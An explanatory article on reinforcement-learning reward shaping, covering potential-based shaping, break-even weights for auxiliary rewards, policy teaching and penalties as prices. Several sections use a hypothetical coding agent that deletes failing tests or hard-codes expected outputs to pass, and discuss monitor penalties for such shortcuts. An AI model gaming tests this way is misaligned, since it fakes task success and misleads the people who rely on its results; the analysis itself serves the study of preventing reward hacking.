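# Can an added reward outweigh the reward an agent was originally trained on?

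## What is an auxiliary reward, and what would it mean for it to outweigh the original one?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. In each situation, or state, the agent chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. The action also leads to a new state, where the agent chooses again, until the episode ends. Training uses these rewards, rather than examples of correct actions, to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. The goal is to increase the total reward.

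The same scheme applies to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy as the model itself, and an episode as one complete response. The reward typically comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

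Taking a small reward now can mean missing a larger one later, so training aims to maximize the return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards discounted. If r₁, r₂, r₃ are the successive rewards, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. (For language models γ is commonly 1, since responses have finite length.) The value of a state is the return that a policy can expect from there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the advantage of an action as the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. An action with a positive advantage therefore has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

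Policy-gradient methods train an agent by estimating the advantage of each action it samples from its policy, then shifting the policy's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages produce larger shifts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version now common for language models, the model writes several answers to one prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a pass has a reward of 1 and a failure 0, two passes out of eight give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The rule also cannot directly reinforce an answer that the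 model never writes.

### The combined reward

A reward that arrives only on success is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may rarely succeed. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard case, an agent that earns +1 for reaching a goal state and nothing anywhere else. Designers often add a second reward to give the agent feedback before it reaches the goal. They also add rewards to discourage behavior that the first reward ignores or even encourages.

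Write R for the original reward, the one that the agent's first or main training serves, and F for the auxiliary reward, meaning any further term, bonus or penalty. The agent then trains on

R + wF

where the weight w sets how much F counts. A penalty is simply an F with negative values. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula as a common one in research on exploration, and notes that practitioners typically fix the weight and tune it by hand. The weight means little on its own, since doubling w does the same as doubling F. A weight of 0.0001 on a term that counts tokens can matter more than a weight of 0.5 on a term that runs from 0 to 1.

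A progress bonus rewards an agent for getting closer to its goal. For the agent with the distant goal, Gupta and colleagues suggest an auxiliary reward based on its distance from that goal. In language-model training, progress can be measured using probability. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning into steps and rewards each step by how much it raises the likelihood of the correct answer. A step that adds no new information earns zero.

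Exploration bonuses reward novelty, whether or not it is useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a simple bonus of 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times the agent has already made the same observation. The bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth, so it fades on its own. *CDE* (2025) applies the idea to language models by rewarding responses that the model itself finds improbable. Because this could also reward improbable nonsense, the method caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the original reward.

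Penalising cheating requires a monitor, a program or model that detects unwanted behaviour during training. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent on the reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, for how much the attempt looks like a shortcut. In the notation above, F is −ψ and w is λ. The experiments use values of λ from 0.5 to 10.

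A length penalty subtracts from the reward for every token in an answer. In the form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer receives 1 minus a small factor times its length, and a wrong answer receives 0. The factor has to be small to keep length from dominating the overall reward. With a factor of 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens receives 0.8, which is still more than a wrong answer receives, but a correct answer of 12,000 tokens receives −0.2, which is less.

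Finally, the KL penalty grows as the trained policy moves away from a reference policy, which is often the model as it was before this round of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Reward hacking is obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Yang and colleagues recount a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game, rewarded for collecting items, circled a small area to collect the same ones repeatedly and never finished the race. An auxiliary reward, such as the cheating penalty, can defend against reward hacking, but Yang and colleagues point out that each added term also gives the policy something new to exploit.

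### What "outweigh" can mean

The useful way to judge whether F outweighs R is by what F changes, rather than by its share of the total reward. Suppose every answer receives a bonus of 100 on top of its 0 or 1 for correctness. F is then at least 99% of the reward, but the group's mean also rises by 100, so every advantage stays the same. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves this for GRPO with any added reward that settles to a constant. (Giving the same constant at every step would be different, because longer episodes would collect more of it.) There are three different things F might change.

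An added reward might change which policy earns the most. Whether it does depends on the rewards and the environment, so one could in principle settle the question without training anything. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent with an added reward for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The change can also be intended. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), on obstacle avoidance, the best policy under the original reward leaves almost no gap between the agent and the obstacle. The added term moves the penalty boundary outward so that the best policy keeps a real margin. Added rewards of the kind known as potential-based shaping provably cannot change the best policy.

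F might instead outweigh R in the training updates. This depends less on the size of F than on how much F varies between the answers the agent actually produces, compared with how much R varies between them. The constant bonus of 100 is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on the updates. A tiny penalty can determine the whole update if R is equal across the group of answers.

Or F might change what an already trained agent does. *Kevin* (2025), a report on training language models to write GPU code, describes a run that added a length penalty to the reward for a model that already reasoned at length before answering. After 10 training steps, the model no longer wrote out its reasoning at all. The training reward also collapsed, so the model had apparently moved to a policy that received less reward than its previous one. This large change in behaviour is hard to explain by saying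 that the penalty made short answers the highest-reward ones.

### A coding agent that can solve or cheat

These can differ even in a very small example. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 when its tests pass. It can try to solve the task, which works 30% of the time, or delete the failing test, which always works. Under R alone, trying to solve the task earns 0.3 on average and deleting the test earns 1. Now suppose we add a penalty, F = −1 for every deleted test, with a weight of 0.8 and a monitor that never makes mistakes.

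| Attempt | R | F | R + 0.8F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, tests pass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest, tests fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the failing test | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Honest work still averages 0.3 and cheating now earns 0.2, so the penalty has changed which policy is best. The two would tie at a weight of 0.7, the break-even weight. But suppose the agent had already trained on R alone until it deleted the test every time. In eight attempts, it deletes the test each time and gets a reward of 0.2. Because the rewards are all equal, the advantages are all zero. The penalty therefore drives no update, and the agent goes on cheating even though honest work has a higher average reward.

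The pattern changes if F is instead a length penalty of 0.0001 per token. The same agent's eight attempts all pass, so R is 1 for each, and their rewards differ only because of length. An attempt of 300 tokens gets 0.97, and one of 500 gets 0.95. Every advantage now comes from F, although F subtracts only a few hundredths from the reward. Training will make the cheating shorter but won't push the agent towards honesty, and cheating will still get a much higher reward than solving the task.

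A third version starts with an agent that has learned to attempt honest solutions and rarely edits its test files. It then gets an exploration bonus, F, for editing files it has seldom edited. It edits the tests more often, and sooner or later one of these edits removes a failing test and earns the full reward. From then on, R reinforces the deletions by itself, while the bonus shrinks towards zero. The trained agent now cheats instead of solving the task. But cheating was the policy with the highest reward before the bonus was added, and it still is, so F has changed the agent without changing which policy is best.

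### Adding the reward at the start or later

The effect of F depends largely on when it is added. The penalty with weight 0.8 did nothing to an agent that had already settled on deleting tests, but it can slightly favour honest attempts if it applies from the first update, when the agent still tries both methods. Suppose a group of eight contains four deleted tests and four honest attempts, one of which passes. The mean reward is 0.225. Relative to that mean, the honest attempts total 0.1 and the deletions total −0.1 (dividing by the standard deviation would not change the signs). Without the penalty, the honest attempts would total −1.5. F therefore helps decide which behaviour becomes established if it is present from the start, but if it is added later, it can act only on what the agent still does.

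Adding F early and leaving it unchanged may not always be best. *EnvRL* (2026) describes a related dilemma for auxiliary training objectives, which are separate learning tasks rather than rewards but also carry weights. With a large fixed weight, the auxiliary objective can dominate late in training, when the agent should be focusing on its reward. A small fixed weight gives too little guidance early on. The method therefore starts with a large weight and gradually reduces it.

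There is reason to limit length penalties at any stage of training. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training agents to judge code, alternates phases with and without a length penalty. The phases without it are meant to leave room for longer attempts. The penalty applies only to long attempts that earned at least 0.9 of raw reward, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, so failures and rare successes on hard problems are not penalised. Even with these limits, when a comparison run left the penalty on continuously, median response length fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, the median number of interaction turns from 10 to 7, and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

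## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged, however large they are?

The theory of harmless added rewards grew out of training runs that went wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. To speed up learning, they added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap earned it the added reward while it headed towards the goal and lost it nothing on the way back.

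The soccer player that keeps touching the ball instead of trying to win fails in the same way. Touches are quick and repeatable while goals are rare, so the reward for touches can add up to more than the reward for goals.

A smaller bonus might fix either problem, but the designer would have to find a safe weight for every new task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward, and found a form that is safe at any weight. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state looks. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s', add

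F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor of the return. The agent earns the rise in potential when it moves somewhere more promising and pays for the fall when it moves back. For the soccer player, the potential could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise. Gaining the ball then earns γ and losing it costs 1, and after discounting the two cancel, so repeated touches bring no profit.

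By the theorem, a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R. This holds for any weight w on F, because multiplying a potential by w gives another potential.

### Why the added terms cancel

Take any run that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and s₃. With the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. After three steps only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains, and after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run does end, giving the final state a potential of zero removes that term. Either way, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

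Now let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Since every run from s loses the same amount, so does the average:

Q(s, a) under R + F = Q(s, a) under R − Φ(s)

The shift depends only on the state, so the ranking of actions does not change. If one action was better than another by 2, it is still better by 2. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that this equation holds for every policy, including bad ones. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. Advantages do not change either, because the value of the state falls by the same Φ(s) as the return of each action.

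Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if an added reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) add in a footnote to *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the form is necessary if one knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. An added reward without this form can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. In the coding example, the penalty for deleting tests does not have this form, but deletion remains the best policy when the penalty's weight is below the break-even value of 0.7. A designer who knows the task well can therefore consider more than potential-based rewards. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the full set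 of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### A loop with three states

Suppose an agent moves from A to B to C. From C it can enter the goal, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or return to A. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A naive designer adds a reward of 3 for every step towards the goal. A more careful designer assigns a potential of 0 to A, 3 to B, 6 to C and 0 to the goal.

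| Move | Original reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| C to the goal | 10 | 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

Under the original reward, going straight from A to the goal returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and circling for ever returns 0. The naive bonus raises the return of the direct route to 8.1 + 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 16.23. With the bonus, the first lap of the circle earns 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, and each later lap is worth 0.729 (0.9³) times the one before. Circling for ever therefore returns 5.7 / (1 − 0.729), or about 21.0, which is more than the agent gets by going to the goal.

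With the potential, one lap adds 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. The direct route also gains nothing, so the two returns are still 8.1 and 0. Multiplying every potential by 100 makes the lap add 270 + 216 − 486, which is also 0. Starting from B, the return for going to the goal drops from 9 to 6, and the return for circling drops from 0 to −3. Both fall by 3, the potential of B, so going to the goal is still better by 9.

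Without discounting, an added reward can change the best behaviour even if the agent gains only a little each time it repeats a loop. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a naive bonus adds 3 for each step forward. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that can repeat them indefinitely will eventually collect more than 100. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back gives −4 and the two steps total −2, the same as without the bonus.

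### A head start that experience can correct

Many agents learn by keeping a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. Q-learning is the standard example. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the potential-based reward on top of R. The other receives R alone, but its initial estimates in each state s are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved by induction that if both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step. In the loop above, suppose the learner with the added reward starts with all its estimates at zero. When it first moves from A to B, it receives 2.7, so its estimate was 2.7 too low. The other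 learner receives nothing for the move, but its estimates for the actions in B start at 3. Since 0.9 × 3 is 2.7, its estimate for the move was also 2.7 too low.

The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most methods of choosing actions use only the differences between estimates, so they give both learners the same probabilities for their next action. These methods include taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without an occasional random choice, and the softmax rule, which makes actions with higher estimates more probable.

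A potential-based reward therefore works like an initial guess at the values Q-learning estimates. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any initial guess, as long as it keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably, so the guess eventually stops mattering. An ordinary bonus has a lasting effect because the agent earns it again on every lap.

A potential based on good guesses of state values can help a great deal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. The best action would then have a total expected reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. Designers can only approximate this potential. In one of the grid experiments Klassen describes, each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 (otherwise the agent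 goes in a random direction), so the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora warns that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions before it first reaches the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time. The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long training takes to find it, so if training stops early, a poor potential can still determine what the agent does.

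### Conditions on the guarantee

When an episode stops in a state with a non-zero potential, the cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) behind. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. From a state with zero potential, the combined rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state that earns 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

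The fix is to treat the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, so that the added reward on the last step cancels what the earlier steps added. This also applies when a time limit cuts the episode short, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Dropping the added reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier proposed, does not work because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

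With γ at 0.9 and a potential of −10 everywhere, the added reward is a fixed bonus of −9 + 10 = 1 per step. In a task that never ends, this bonus doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy collects the same discounted total of 10. In a task with episodes, the bonus alone favours longer episodes. Setting the final potential to zero corrects this by making the last added reward 10, the same discounted total the agent would have collected from that step onwards if the task had continued for ever.

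Designers sometimes update the potentials during training, for example by computing them from what the agent has learned so far. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the terms still cancel if the formula uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. They tested this on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the square received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Across 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route in both versions, although more slowly than agents with no added reward.

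Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potentials change during learning, because initial estimates cannot account for later potentials. For a single agent the difference affects only exploration, but when several agents learn together it can have a permanent effect on their behaviour. Devlin and Kudenko also trained two agents on a game with a reward of 10 for coordinating, −10 for failing to coordinate and 5 for choosing a safe option. Without an added reward, the agents learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of cases. They did so more often with potentials that kept changing at random. Coordinating and playing safe are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Potential-based rewards leave the set of equilibria unchanged, but they can influence which one the agents reach.

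Potentials rate states, which makes it harder to use them for advice about actions, such as encouraging a particular action wherever it is available. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any such advice into potentials automatically. Their agent reverses the sign of the advice, learns a second table of estimates from it, and uses those estimates, which change as it learns, as potentials for pairs of states and actions. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded moves to the right or down. When the advice was added as a plain bonus, the agent got worse over time because it found a loop it could repeat for reward. When the same advice was converted into potentials, the agent learned faster.

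Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the method's proof. When the potential depends on the action, the shift in Q does too, so the ranking of actions can change. To recover the original ranking, the agent has to add the current potential back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead added back the initial potential, which was zero. On a four-square grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, agents using the original method failed to learn the best route, even with more exploration. Agents using the corrected method learned it, but when given good advice, they learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

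Harutyunyan and colleagues had themselves shown that the converted reward comes to equal the advice on average, so misleading advice should produce a reward that misleads the agent in much the same way. Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions. The weight on the advice falls to zero over a set number of episodes, so the final policy depends only on R.

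### A humanoid robot learning to run

Most tests of the theory use small grids or simple balancing tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms of added reward on a simulated humanoid robot. The original reward was for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for jerky or strained movement. The added reward was based on scores for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. In some runs the robot received these scores directly at each step, and in others it received the change in the scores from one step to the next.

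The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher original reward. The larger difference was in reliability, with a final variance over ten runs of 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no added reward. The researchers then varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based terms were far less sensitive to this, whereas large direct weights made the robot give up original reward. Direct rewards also had more influence on how the robot ran. With them, its average height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the rewarded height, compared with 0.639 metres with potentials.

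These results fit the theorem but do not test it exactly, because the researchers used γ = 1 in the added reward and 0.99 in the return. They did this because training was unstable with discounted potentials. The mismatch leaves a direct reward of (1 − 0.99)Φ(s'), or 1% of the new state's potential, at each step. Discounting can also make the added reward negative when the agent makes progress. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to one of 101 gives an added reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01.

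Robots trained without any added reward tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this stance made the robots more stable early in training and then persisted, although it hurt their performance in fast turns. Both kinds of added reward removed the habit. A potential-based reward can do this without changing which policy is best, by steering training past a habit that would otherwise persist.

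### Language models and the final repayment

If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, the potential-based rewards over a language model's whole answer add up to minus the potential of the prompt. Every answer to that prompt therefore gets the same added reward, so if GRPO uses only each answer's total reward, the addition affects the updates no more than the constant bonus of 100 did. Potential-based rewards can make a difference only in methods that give separate credit to parts of an answer.

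*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses something close to a potential, rewarding each reasoning step for raising the likelihood of the correct answer. If the likelihood rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the two steps earn 0.3 and 0.4. The guarantee would also require subtracting 0.9 at the end, which brings the total to −0.2, the same as for any other answer to the prompt. Without that subtraction, reasoning that makes the correct answer look likely earns extra reward, and the best policy can change. If falls in likelihood weren't penalized, the bicycle's problem would return, because a model could gain reward by lowering the likelihood and raising it again.

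Potential-based terms also can't impose a lasting penalty, because the reward added at the end cancels it. A length penalty of 0.0001 per token corresponds to a potential of −0.0001 times the number of tokens so far. Under the guarantee, a 2,000-token answer would lose 0.2 along the way and get 0.2 back at the end, so a shorter answer would have no advantage. The coding agent would likewise get back the 0.8 penalty for deleting a test, so it would again receive 1 for deletion and 0.3 for honest work. A designer who wants the trained agent to write less, or to stop deleting tests, needs a term that is not potential-based.

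## How large must an added reward be to change which behaviour is best?

An added reward that is not potential-based can change which policy is best, and its size then matters. With two policies, the critical size takes one line of arithmetic. Let A be the best policy under the original reward and B a rival. Write R(A) and R(B) for their original returns, and F(A) and F(B) for their auxiliary returns before weighting. At weight w the two policies earn R(A) + wF(A) and R(B) + wF(B). If B collects more auxiliary return than A, it wins once

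w > [R(A) − R(B)] / [F(B) − F(A)]

The fraction gives the break-even weight, which is the original return that the agent gives up by switching to B divided by the auxiliary return that it gains. For the coding agent, switching from deleting the test to honest work loses 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in original return and gains 0 − (−1) = 1 in auxiliary return, so the break-even weight is 0.7, as found earlier. If switching to another behaviour gains no auxiliary return, no weight can make that behaviour the better choice.

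The formula for the break-even weight uses only the differences in reward between policies. If the best policy under the original reward earns 1,000 and a rival earns 999, the added reward has to make up a loss of only 1. Multiplying the original reward by 100 multiplies every difference in original reward by 100, and so multiplies every break-even weight by 100.

When A has several rivals, the first to overtake it as the weight rises is the one with the lowest ratio, which may not be the one the designer had in mind. Suppose the coding agent can also hard-code the outputs that the tests expect, which works 80% of the time and gets a suspicion score of only 0.5. Compared with deleting the test, hard-coding loses 0.2 of the original reward and gains 0.5 of the added reward, so it becomes the best policy at a weight of 0.4. Honest work overtakes hard-coding only at a weight of 1. A designer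 who calculated the break-even of 0.7 between deletion and honest work, then set the weight to 0.8 for safety, would get hard-coding, which earns 0.4 at that weight, against 0.3 for honest work and 0.2 for deletion.

### A small payment that never stops

An agent is ten steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It can instead go round a loop for ever and receive a reward of w per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the goal's reward arrives on the tenth step and is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, at the start. The loop is worth w + 0.99w + 0.99²w + … = w/(1 − 0.99) = 100w. Looping is therefore better once w exceeds about 0.009, which is less than a hundredth of the goal's reward.

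| γ | Return from the goal | Return from the loop | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 10w | 0.039 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 100w | 0.0091 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 1,000w | 0.00099 |

The best policy is the one that collects the most reward in total, so here a repeated bonus of 0.01 can outweigh a single reward of 1. The more patient the agent, the smaller the bonus needed to change which policy is best. Increasing the goal's reward raises the required bonus only in proportion. If the goal's reward were 100, bonuses of 0.92 would still make the loop the better policy at γ = 0.99.

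### A size that is always safe

Designers can rarely list all the rivals. A cruder calculation needs only a limit on the added reward at each step. Suppose the weighted term wF always lies between −ε and ε. Over a run that never ends, it can raise a policy's return by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), and lower it by at most the same amount. In the worst case it raises a rival by that much and lowers the best policy by that much. So if

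2ε/(1−γ) < the smallest gap between the best policy's return and that of any worse policy

then the best policy stays best, whatever form the term takes.

If the goal and the loop are the only options, the gap is 0.914 and any ε below about 0.0046 is safe. This threshold is half the true break-even value because the bound allows for an added term that both rewards the loop and penalises the route to the goal. For a term that only rewards or only penalises, the factor of 2 drops out.

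The bound gets much stricter if there is also an eleven-step route to the goal. That route returns 0.904, so the smallest gap shrinks to 0.009 and the safe ε to about 0.00005, even though an agent that took the longer route would lose only 1% of its return. A designer who can accept a small loss may prefer to use the same arithmetic to limit the loss instead. A policy that is best under the combined reward loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in original return, which is 0.1 when ε is 0.0005.

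In an undiscounted episode of at most T steps, T replaces 1/(1−γ). A length penalty of 0.0001 per token can therefore outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

### The cheapest sufficient incentive

An added reward within the safe bound leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Research on policy teaching studies the opposite problem of how to change the behaviour with as little added reward as possible. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the examples of a teacher who hands out gold stars and parents who offer more television time to a child who comes straight home. The teacher and parents cannot impose actions and can only attach rewards to them.

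Suppose the designer wants the agent to follow a particular target policy. The problem is then to choose a new reward R′ so as to

minimise ‖R′ − R‖

subject to: return of the target under R′ ≥ return of π under R′ + m, for every other policy π

Here R′ − R is the added reward, and the bars denote its overall size, for example the largest change to any one reward or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The margin m makes the target behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, so that an agent that is only nearly optimal still follows it.

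Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that it is enough to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 80 neighbours, out of 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) policies. The paper frames the designer as an attacker who tampers with an agent's rewards, and measures policies by average reward per step instead of discounted return, but the same mathematics applies to teaching. The problem becomes a convex program with linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently, and it always has a solution.

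Their bounds on the cost also show what drives it. For each alternative action in each state, take the neighbour that uses it and compute

(neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + m) / share of time the neighbour spends in that state

counting negative results as zero. Subtracting this amount from the alternative's reward, and leaving the target's own rewards alone, is always sufficient. The cost therefore grows with the target's initial disadvantage and with the margin, and it grows as the state becomes rarer. If a bad action raises the average reward by 0.05 per step and the agent meets the choice on one step in ten, the charge must be 0.5 each time, before any margin. If the agent meets it on one step in a hundred, the charge must be 5. A rare temptation that pays as much on average as a common one needs a much larger single penalty.

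Teaching is harder when the designer has no particular policy in mind. For a chosen target policy, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, solve the problem with a linear program. But Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the most valuable behaviour the designer can induce with a limited budget of added reward is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their proof rewrites the knapsack problem, a known NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, as a teaching problem. Carrying an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the designer the item's value, so the designer must choose which items to reward the agent for carrying without exceeding the budget.

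The designer in Zhang and Parkes's model may also not know the agent's original reward, which is needed to compute a break-even weight. The designer therefore guesses a reward that fits the agent's behaviour so far, offers the incentive that would work if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. If the agent doesn't behave as predicted, the designer rules out that guess and others like it. In their experiments, this took very few rounds on problems of up to 20 states and 5 actions.

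A safety penalty usually has a looser aim than either of these: it should rule out certain actions, and any good policy without them will do. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, write this as minimising

‖R′ − R‖ − λ × (the agent's performance under the original reward)

subject to the condition that every nearly optimal policy under R′ avoids the forbidden actions. The number λ sets how much the designer cares about the original task. One might expect the extra freedom to make the problem easier, but Banihashem and colleagues proved that even approximating the cheapest solution is NP-hard, because the number of acceptable policies can be exponential.

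The smallest sufficient change in reward can be calculated exactly when actions don't affect later states, as in the coding agent's one-off choice. Deleting the test earns 1, and honest work earns 0.3 on average. Suppose honest work must come out ahead by 0.1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. The smallest change then raises honest work to 0.7 and lowers deletion to 0.6. Each reward moves by 0.4, for a total size of about 0.57, whereas a penalty on deletion alone would have a size of 0.8. The agent's best policy depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so splitting the change makes it smaller without affecting which action is best. If there were three ways to cheat that each earned 1, the smallest change would raise honest work by 0.6 and lower each cheat by only 0.2, because raising the reward for honest work improves its position against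 all three cheats at once.

For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on how much the reward must change. With λ at zero, the change must be at least (1−γ)/2 times a gap in value between the best actions and the allowed ones. This is the same as the safe bound, but here it sets the minimum change needed. They also tested a search method on small navigation tasks. In one, three goals gave rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the first was forbidden. Making the best permitted policy optimal gave an objective of 14.96, where lower is better. The search instead steered the agent to the goal worth 5, with an objective of 3.82. The behaviour that needs the smallest change in reward can therefore be quite different from the best behaviour allowed.

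### Penalties as prices

Often a designer wants to limit a behaviour without ending it. Take a coding agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks alone and on all of them if it asks a person for help, and suppose that people have time to help with only 10% of tasks. The designer wants to maximise the original return R(π) while the rate of requests C(π) stays at or below d = 0.1. The standard method folds the limit into the reward:

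R(π) − μ[C(π) − d]

The number μ is a nonnegative Lagrange multiplier. Since μd is the same for every policy, the agent in effect trains on R − μC, which is the original reward minus an ordinary penalty of μ per request.

Asking raises the chance of success by 0.7. If the penalty for asking is below 0.7, the best policy always asks, and if it is above 0.7, the best policy never asks. The right multiplier sets the penalty at exactly 0.7, where every rate of asking earns the same total reward. The designer wants the policy that asks on a random 10% of tasks, for a return of 0.37, but no fixed penalty makes that policy better than all the others.

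This difficulty arises because all the tasks are alike. If help raises the chance of success by 0.9 on a tenth of the tasks and by less than 0.7 on the rest, a penalty of 0.8 for asking makes the agent ask only on that tenth. A fixed penalty can therefore limit a behaviour to certain situations if the behaviour is worth more in those situations than in others.

Sometimes no fixed weight on the auxiliary reward makes a compromise policy the best one. Suppose three policies have original and auxiliary returns of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.5) and (0, 1). The middle policy beats the first only at weights above 1.2 and the last only at weights below 0.8, so it never has the highest weighted sum. Yet it is the best choice if the designer needs an auxiliary return of at least 0.5 from a policy that does not randomise. Choosing between the other two policies at random, with equal probability, would do slightly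 better on average, with 0.5 on each reward, but each run would satisfy only one of the two aims.

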